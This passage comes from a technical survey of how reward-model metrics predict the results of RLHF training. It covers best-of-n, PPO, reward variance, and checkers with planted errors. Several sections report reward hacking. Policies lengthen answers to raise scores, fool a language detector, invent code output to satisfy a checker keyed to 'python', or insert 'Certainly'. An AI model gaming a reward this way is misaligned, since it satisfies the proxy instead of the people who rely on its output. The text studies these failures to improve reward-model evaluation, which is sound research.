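Accuracy on the policy's own responses had the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n, but most of the differences are within the variation between repeated samples. The policy wrote these responses before optimization, so the experiment did not test accuracy on the responses it wrote afterwards, where on-policy error causes harm.

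The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good response and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that how the reward model scores very good responses matters more for PPO because PPO pushes the policy further.

The correlation also depended on which category of prompts was used to measure accuracy, and the matching category was not always the best predictor. On safety prompts, the ratio had a correlation with safety accuracy of 0.687 under best-of-n and 0.533 under PPO. Its correlations with accuracy on difficult chat prompts were similar, at 0.705 and 0.521. Under PPO, safety accuracy was the best predictor for every category except code, including ordinary chat (0.611). Accuracy on mathematics prompts was only weakly correlated with PPO's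 results on mathematics (0.145). PPO trains one set of parameters on all the prompts, so an error on one category can affect the others, whereas best-of-n treats each prompt separately.

Wen and colleagues recommend collecting more responses per prompt. With five responses instead of two, accuracy's correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The best of their alternative statistics, the rank correlation $\xi$, reached 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO. These gains are small and partly come from having more data. When the total number of responses was fixed, more responses per prompt still generally beat more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of human comparisons was fixed, the advantage remained for best-of-n but mostly disappeared for PPO.

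Expected calibration error barely predicted the ratio, with a correlation of 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. It measures whether a reward model's confidence is justified. The calculation sorts pairs by the difference in score, converts each difference into a predicted probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and compares this probability with the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. A weak correlation is to be expected, because multiplying every score by ten makes a reward model wildly overconfident but doesn't change which responses best-of-n selects. Calibration can look more useful in a mixed population of reward models, because the well-calibrated ones also tend to be accurate, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found on a newer benchmark.

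### What accuracy would predict if errors were random noise

Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy and harm should be related in the simplest case. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, $\hat r = r + z$, where both terms are normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. Let

$$s = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}.$$

A response with proxy reward $c$ then has an expected true reward of $sc$. As with the noise Gao and colleagues described, the true reward never falls.

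Now draw two responses at random. Their true rewards differ by a normal variable with variance $2\sigma_r^2$, and noise with variance $2\sigma_z^2$ disturbs this difference. The proxy orders the pair correctly if the noise does not reverse the sign. The true and the proxy difference have a correlation of $\sqrt{s}$, and two normal variables with that correlation share a sign with probability

$$a = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

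This closed form is equivalent to the integral for the accuracy $a$ that Wen and colleagues solved numerically. The same assumptions determine the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n. If the largest of $n$ standard normal draws averages $M_n$, selecting with a perfect reward model gains $\sigma_r M_n$ and using the proxy gains $\sqrt{s}\,\sigma_r M_n$. The ratio is therefore $\sqrt{s}$ for every $n$.

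| Ranking accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain per unit of proxy gain ($s$) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Normalised drop ratio ($\sqrt{s}$) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Accuracy would be a perfect measure if each level of accuracy went with exactly one level of harm, but among the real reward models, proxies of similar accuracy led to different amounts of harm. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as $n$ increased. When the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

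Independent noise cannot produce such a decline, so some errors must depend on the response. For example, a reward model that ranks responses correctly except for putting the worst 1% at the top has an accuracy of 98%. Best-of-1,280 sampling with this model almost certainly returns one of those worst responses, whereas a model with the same accuracy but only independent noise would keep 99.8% of the attainable gain.

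Accuracy also ignores the direction of the error. It stays the same when the gold and proxy reward models are swapped, but the harm changes in Wen and colleagues' plots. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a related limit, that no function of pairwise error and distance from the reference policy bounds the loss of true reward for every problem. It also shows that pairwise error can be zero while squared error is arbitrarily large.

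### Judging benchmarks by overoptimization

The test pairs may be the problem, and mathematics is a good domain for testing this because answers are right or wrong. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of building a test set from the same 500 math problems, using 14 public reward models that other groups had trained.

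They judged each design by how well its scores tracked a measure of overoptimization. To compute the measure, they took 1,024 answers per problem from a policy and let the reward model pick the best of $n$ for increasing $n$. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the results, writing $x$ for the distance $d$. If $f$ is the curve for selection by the true reward and $g$ is the true reward obtained when the proxy selects, the degree of overoptimization is

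$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ is the largest distance reached. Kim and colleagues computed it once with correct answers as the true reward and once with a gold reward model. A perfect proxy has $\gamma = 0$. The name is a little misleading, because a proxy that picks at random has $g = 0$ and hence $\gamma = 1$, although its true reward never falls. In effect, $\gamma$ measures the share of the attainable gain that is lost at any stage, much like one minus the normalised drop ratio.

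The design that copies RewardBench's mathematics section explained only 3% of the variation in $\gamma$ for one policy, a version of Mistral 7B specialized in mathematics. In this design, people wrote the correct solutions, which average 219 tokens, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones, which are much longer, so a reward model can score well by preferring short answers. OpenAssistant's reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on this design, but best-of-64 with it solved only 26.2% of the problems, the worst result of all 14. A reward model from Qwen that grades each step scored 66.4%, and best-of-64 with it solved 52.8%.

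Kim and colleagues drew three lessons about test-set design, each supported by the share of variation in $\gamma$ that a design explained for this policy. First, correct and wrong answers should differ in little except correctness. The share rose to 82% when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions and the wrong answers came from a range of models. Second, each problem should have several comparisons. Using three wrong answers instead of one raised the share to 92%. Third, the responses should come from many models. The share fell to 21% when three stylistic variants of a wrong answer from GPT-4o replaced the answers from different models.

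Using multiple responses helped, as Wen and colleagues also found, though the gain is far larger here. Neither policy supplied any of the test responses, so a test set can predict best-of-n well without including the policy's own responses. However, the conditions were favourable because $\gamma$ and the test sets used the same problems.

The results for PPO were less clear. Designs that tracked $\gamma$ most closely predicted PPO results somewhat worse than others, with one explaining 74% of the variation and another over 83%. Kim and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A simpler explanation is that $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n, so a test fitted closely to it favours what matters for best-of-n. The difference may also be noise, since the policies PPO trained with ten different reward models solved between 26.0%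 and 30.2% of 500 problems, each with a standard error of about two points.

Outside mathematics, they tested nine reward models with best-of-16. On safety prompts, scores on the benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) had a strong negative correlation with how often the selected responses correctly complied or refused. Scores on their own design had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the same measure. *RM-Bench* had reported that higher scores were associated with larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics, so its success in those domains did not carry over to safety.

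### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Two further studies compared the benchmark scores of public or newly built reward models with the performance of policies trained on them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, came closest to measuring what people want because they used human votes instead of a gold model. They had nine leading reward models each score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen one for DPO training. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

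Ranking accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompts, which they take as a sign that training exploits any weak spot. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 language models predicted almost nothing. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the human votes.

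With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest of many candidates. The policies also differed little. Their ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was rated 1178 before training, so the worst reward models mostly failed to help and did no clear harm.

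In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used more reward models and two optimizers. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute for AI model, on seven standard tests of language models. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results.

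Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reward models with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 each raised this average to between 59.5 and 60.7, with no sign that a higher score helped. Three reward models with higher scores, from 69 to 73, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. These three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the nine that worked better started from Tulu models, as did the policy. Two reward models whose training prompts differed from those in PPO also did worse than the nine. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

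### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the reward models differ in quality. Malik and colleagues published the results of each run, and the correlation between benchmark score and outcome changes completely with the selection:

| Reward models compared | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without 3 deliberately bad ones, trained on flipped preferences | 0.65 | −0.72 |
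| Also without the 5 with mismatched models or prompts | 0.71 | −0.26 |

A few very poor reward models can create a strong correlation between test score and PPO result. Among reward models that a developer might seriously consider, higher scores went with worse PPO results. Frick and colleagues' test of human preferences does no better on the same 14 runs, with a correlation of −0.29.

Other results fit this explanation. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels, accuracy predicted harm much less well than when they varied model size, possibly because the reward models were so similar. In *R-Align* (2026), which tested reward models that explain their verdicts, accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and correlated at 0.37 with results after training. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked top models from RewardBench, which left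 little variation in RewardBench scores for predicting results.

The optimizer also matters. In the table, the correlation for the same 14 reward models changes sign with the optimizer. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the reference policy already produces, and it uses only the order of their scores. PPO can move the policy to responses unlike those in any test set, and the size of the score differences affects how it learns. Razin and colleagues argue that a reward model's scores must also vary enough for the policy to learn from them. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO trains only on responses collected before optimization, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit new errors in the reward model. The strength of optimization matters as well. In Wen and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty of 0.05 raised accuracy's Spearman correlation with the drop ratio from 0.48 to 0.67, and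 doubling the penalty lowered the correlation slightly.

The studies also measure different harms. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each PPO run across several settings. That is sensible for a developer who can stop training at the right moment, but it hides any later collapse. Two reward models that reach the same peak look equally good even if one ruins the policy soon afterwards. Wen and colleagues score the final policy after PPO without a penalty to restrain it, so their scores would reveal such a collapse.

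Even a measure of final quality can miss how a policy raised its reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which also gave the best results on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. Across the whole series, however, a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) even found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models, but it evaluated them with other reward models, which may share errors with the ones under test. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) questions accuracy as a measure because it counts every misordered pair as equally bad, even if the error never misleads training.

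## Accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and reward variance

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses, and accuracy reflects only the order of the scores. To examine both limitations, Razin and colleagues measured accuracy separately on responses from the policy about to be trained (on-policy accuracy) and on responses from other models (off-policy accuracy). They also measured how far apart the reward model's scores are, which they call reward variance. They took all three measurements before optimization.

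### Order and spacing

For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, reward variance is the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is half the mean squared difference between the scores of two independent samples. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy produces each equally often. A reward model that gives exactly these scores has a variance of 0.17. One that scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 has the same perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.00007. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy produces the middle response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the first reward model's variance falls to 0.005, even though its scores are the same.

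Reward variance does not measure error, since reversing the sign of every score leaves it unchanged. Its formula does not include the true reward, so a developer can compute it before training without any human labels.

The exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum $\pi_\beta$ suggests why it might still matter. Writing $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization and differentiating gives

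$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[\hat r(x,y)] = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[\hat r(x,y)].$$

As optimization becomes stronger, the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the current reward variance.

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing reward models requires a common scale. Razin and colleagues scored 10 responses to each of 500 prompts and divided by the standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. The total variance is then 1, and the average reward variance across prompts is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which provide no training signal for favoring one response to a prompt over another.

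### Why low variance slows training

Theorem 1 gives a minimum time for training to achieve anything. It assumes exact gradients and a vanishingly small learning rate, with rewards between −1 and 1. Let $V$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Unless the KL penalty is very strong, the time until the mean reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$ satisfies

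$$t_\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2B^2}\; V^{-1/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens and $B$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's token scores.

The proof starts from the gradient of the mean proxy reward, in which each response is weighted by how far its score lies from the mean, so the gradient is zero if all scores are equal. To bound the gradient when scores are nearly equal, the proof splits the responses at a distance $c$ from the mean. Responses that score within $c$ of the mean contribute at most $2LBc$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the policy produces the other responses with probability at most $V/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LBV/c^2$. Setting $c = V^{1/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $V^{1/3}$, and the gradient is then at most $6LBV^{1/3}$. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already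 shown that a small spread of rewards makes the gradient vanish, including under PPO.

A small gradient at the start could grow quickly, so the proof also needs a limit on how fast the variance can rise. It shows that $dV/dt \le 24L^2B^2V^{4/3}$, so $V^{-1/3}$ falls at a rate of at most $8L^2B^2$. The policy therefore stays close to where it started for a time proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. No reward can change much during that time, so the theorem applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

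The dependence is weak, since cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold. The theorem also doesn't show that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. It shows that the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to that prompt's reward variance, and uses this result to select training prompts. The improvement is in the training reward, which may not be the true reward.

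Low reward variance has no easy fix. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it did not change the trends in preliminary runs by Razin and colleagues. Adam, the standard optimizer, normalizes the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards, citing the theorem, and reports steadier training on a mathematics dataset. But independent noise averages out of the exact gradient that the theorem assumes. The noise may affect training in practice, but it adds no information about which responses are better.

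### Perfect accuracy with almost no progress

Theorem 2 shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it fast. The proof uses a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response. For such a policy, the minimum training time grows as $V^{-1/2}$.

The slow reward model ranks all responses correctly, but its scores all lie within an interval of width $1/T$, where $T$ can be arbitrarily large. Its variance is therefore at most $1/T^2$, and the time to any fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to $T$. The fast reward model gives one good response a score of 1 and all the others scores close to zero, ranking those others in reverse. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training still finds the good response, in a time at most proportional to the inverse of that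 response's initial probability. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so it does not imply that accurate reward models are generally slow.

Dividing the slow reward model's scores by their standard deviation would restore the spread for a single prompt. But training usually applies one scale to all prompts, and a reward model may separate responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, so rescaling may not restore the spread on every prompt.

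The theorem does not apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues did not measure variance, so their comparison of response sources cannot test this difference between the two methods.

By Theorem 3, the best reward model depends on the starting policy, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot be right for every policy. The proof uses two good responses and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different one of those responses and the same low score to everything else. If a policy sometimes produces the first response but almost never the second, the second reward model gives nearly all its outputs the same score, and training stalls. If the policy instead produces the second response sometimes and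 the first almost never, training stalls with the first reward model. Both policies start with the same true reward, so the difference does not come from one being better.

### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model. The policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models from the same fine-tuned model, using about 33,000 comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. The share of comparisons between the policy's own responses varied across the training sets from 0% to 100%. The rest used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' outputs.

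A sixth reward model has perfect accuracy and low variance by design. It returns ArmoRM's scores but multiplies them by 0.001 for half of the training prompts. The order of responses to each prompt stays the same, but training gets almost no signal from those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
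| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training only on the policy's own responses raised on-policy accuracy by about 7 points compared with training on none of them, but lowered off-policy accuracy by 13 points. When 75% of the training pairs were on-policy, on-policy accuracy was almost at its highest and off-policy accuracy was only 3 points below its highest.

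The policy then trained for six epochs with RLOO and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. In this setup an epoch covers only half of the 8,284 prompts, so the gains after one epoch, on which the correlations rest, come from very early in training:

| Measured before training | Pearson correlation with gain in proxy reward | Pearson correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
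| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The accuracy in the last row is measured on both kinds of responses. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy did better than training on ArmoRM directly. ArmoRM has a lower variance than any of the five trained models because about three quarters of the variation in its scores is between prompts.

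The negative correlations for accuracy do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.999. The two measures diverge only for the sixth model, which is perfectly accurate and was designed to have the lowest variance. The published rank correlations fit only one ranking of the six models, from largest to smallest gain in true reward: 50% on-policy, 75%, 100%, 25%, the perfectly accurate model, and 0%. Without the perfectly accurate model, variance and on-policy accuracy both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true gain, compared with −0.3 for off-policy accuracy. For ordinary reward models, this experiment favours testing on the policy's own responses but cannot show that variance is a better predictor than on-policy accuracy.

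Six reward models are also very few. A correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and variance predicted the true gain much less well:

| Correlation with gain in true reward | Main experiment | Smaller policy | Policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | Different gold model | Different normalization |
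|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.409 | 0.259 | 0.391 | 0.279 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.264 | 0.416 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.507 | −0.070 | −0.507 | −0.176 | 0.033 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.286 | 0.732 | 0.808 |

The combined measure did best in four of the five experiments and narrowly beat variance in the fifth. In that experiment, fine-tuning on UltraFeedback had made the policy's responses more like the off-policy ones, so the five trained reward models had similar variances and there was little to predict. Variance still predicted the gain in proxy reward well, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.94 in the repeats.

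In the last column, normalization gave every reward model the same average variance within prompts, so Theorem 1 sets the same minimum time for all of them. Yet variance on the original scale still had a correlation of 0.936 with the proxy gain, which the theorem alone cannot explain.

### Public reward models and different policies

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and six starting policies, and trained each policy for one pass over the prompts. The table gives the gain in true reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

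| Starting policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

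The best reward model changes with the policy, as Theorem 3 allows, but mainly among the smaller policies. GRM-Llama came first for all three larger policies, and for the last policy the differences between reward models are within the variation between runs. In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, reward models from the policy's own lineage worked best, which also fits dependence on the policy, though lineage may matter for reasons other than variance.

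These results are a harder test for variance because nobody designed the reward models to demonstrate its effect. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward. It never produced the largest gain in true reward, and its on-policy accuracy was always the lowest. For four of the six policies, the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward had the highest on-policy accuracy or tied for it. Choosing by RewardBench score would also have picked the best reward model for four policies, and choosing by accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses for only one.

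### How fast training helps and when it starts to hurt

By the identity in the background section, the gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the growth in on-policy error. Reward variance helps predict the gain in proxy reward, but harm comes from the growth in error, which variance does not help predict. For example, a reward model that scores responses purely by length may have high variance, and training on it will quickly produce long responses.

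The evidence on harm points to accuracy instead. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tended to cause reward hacking. With enough training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward, ArmoRM, and it sometimes fell. These observations come from the training curves. The published correlations all concern the first epoch, so they don't test how well a measure predicts the later decline.

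Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy. The perfectly accurate model with low variance increased true reward slowly over training, but it did well for a given KL divergence because it moved the policy in a useful direction. Someone with a fixed training budget might therefore prefer a less accurate reward model with more variance, while someone who can train longer, or who wants to keep the policy close to the reference, has more reason to prefer accuracy.

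Measurements on the initial policy can fail to predict even the speed of later training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses that it already produces often. Reward variance then collapses, however high it was at the start.

Rare errors are a more serious problem for predicting harm. In the earlier three-response example, lowering the proxy reward of the rare, worthless response C from 1 to 0 prevents the collapse under hard optimization. Yet this change leaves the reward variance under the reference policy at 0.0081 and changes on-policy accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

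## Counting only the errors that mislead training

Ranking accuracy treats all misordered pairs alike, so improving on it requires knowing which errors mislead training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues work this out by tracking how each response's probability changes during policy gradient training. They find that some errors do no harm and a few speed up training. They use this analysis to build a version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to mislead the policy.

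### Which responses gain probability

The theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of responses, exact gradients and no KL penalty. The policy holds a number for each response, its logit, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the simplest case, training can change each logit separately. Differentiating the mean proxy reward $\hat V = \sum_y \pi(y)\hat r(y)$ then gives the speed at which each logit moves:

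$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \hat V\big).$$

The term in brackets is the response's advantage. A response's logit rises only if the response scores above the current average, and it rises in proportion to how often the policy already produces that response. The logit of a common response that scores slightly above average can therefore rise faster than that of a rare response that scores far above average.

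In the paper's example, the best response has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three worthless responses, each with a true reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The mean reward is exactly 0. If the policy trains on the true reward itself, the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.4 and the best response's at only 0.05. Because probabilities must sum to one, the best response becomes less likely. Solving the equations numerically, its probability falls to about 0.02% before it recovers, and the mean true reward takes more than 30,000 units of training time to reach 0.9. (With the paper's learning rate of 0.1, one unit is ten steps.)

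Suppose a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. Then only the best response scores above average, and the true reward reaches 0.9 in fewer than 20 units.

By the usual measures, this proxy is very poor. Its average error under the initial policy is 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reward variance before training is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the proxy. This also points to the wrong choice, because the variance collapses only later.

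Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If the best response has initial probability $p$, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the flawed proxy takes at most a multiple of $p^{-1}$. The difference between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows very slowly because the exponents are so close. The theorem also assumes that the policy already gives the mediocre response at least 80% of the time. The numerical example doesn't meet that assumption but still shows a very long delay.

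Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the same trap to the worthless responses. These pull the mean reward below the mediocre response's reward, which gives the mediocre response a positive advantage. Once the policy almost always produces the mediocre response, the best response gains on it only if

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{worthless})} \ \ge\ \frac{r_{\text{mediocre}} - r_{\text{worthless}}}{2\,(r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{mediocre}})}.$$

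With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best response must be 4.5 times as likely as all the worthless ones together, but it starts out one-ninth as likely.

Mei and Osband remove the trap by changing the optimizer. They multiply each response's contribution to the gradient by a weight that becomes very small for rare responses with below-average scores. In a test with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary policy gradient took more than 7,000 steps to escape the trap, and their method escaped much faster. Giving a mediocre response a low score therefore compensates for a weakness in ordinary policy gradient, and is less useful with an optimizer that lacks that weakness. Their proofs assume a separate logit for each response, and their counterexample shows that a trap can return when responses share parameters.

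### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

The formula for the logits leads to five cases:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless the response is the best one |
| A wrong score for a very improbable response | Benign for a limited time |
| A low score for a mediocre response that is likelier than the best one | Beneficial |
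| A mediocre score for a worthless response that is likelier than the best one | Harmful, because training stalls there |
| A score above the best response's for a bad response | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |

Scores below the initial average are usually safe because exact policy gradient never lowers the mean proxy reward. A response that starts below average stays below average, so its own score keeps lowering its logit.

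Similarity between responses can overturn these labels. Language models use the same parameters for every response, so raising one response also moves others. The theory represents this with a feature vector $\phi(y)$ for each response, and the logit then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\ne y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If the mediocre and the best response have features that point in opposing directions, learning the mediocre one actively suppresses the best one, and in some cases the policy never reaches it. If their features are similar enough, learning the mediocre response helps the policy towards the best. Scoring the mediocre response low is then harmful, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can keep the policy from ever getting close to the best attainable reward. Nobody can therefore tell from the reward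 model alone whether an error is beneficial.

They also tried this on language models, using prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise. One proxy gave half a point for each constraint, so it overrated responses that met only one. When the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could leave it stuck on the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. But the all-or-nothing reward taught both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of constraints, half points taught both quickly even where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial probabilities affect the outcome but don't fully determine it.

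### Planted errors in automatic checkers

Mathematics and coding tasks allow a cleaner test because a program can check the answers, and researchers can deliberately add errors to that program. If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they merely weaken the training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that the signal is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so a checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 60% of the signal. Real errors are often more systematic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a coding test that always accepts the same wrong program rewards that program every time, so the error does not average out over repeated attempts.

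*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced regular errors of this kind while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. Wrongly low scores mostly just slowed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

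Wrongly high scores did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the policy improved for a while and then stopped, because by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly everything. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", performance fell almost to zero because the policy learned to write code and invent the code's output. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", performance only plateaued, since the policy could add that word and still reason correctly.

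The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues found a better predictor: whether responses containing the rewarded pattern were correct more or less often than average. Calculating this requires a perfect checker, which they had for their arithmetic task but which most real tasks lack.

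The greater danger of wrongly high scores fits the theory, but it may not hold everywhere. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained coding policies against two language-model checkers. The checker that accepted wrong programs more often led to a much lower peak (0.704 versus 0.871). The paper cautions that, with one run per checker, this does not show that wrongly high scores are intrinsically worse.

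### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the policy's average score to decide which misordered pairs to count. For a test set $S$ of prompts, each with a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$, harm-aware ranking accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S}\mathbf{1}\Big[\hat r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{\hat r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}\Big],$$

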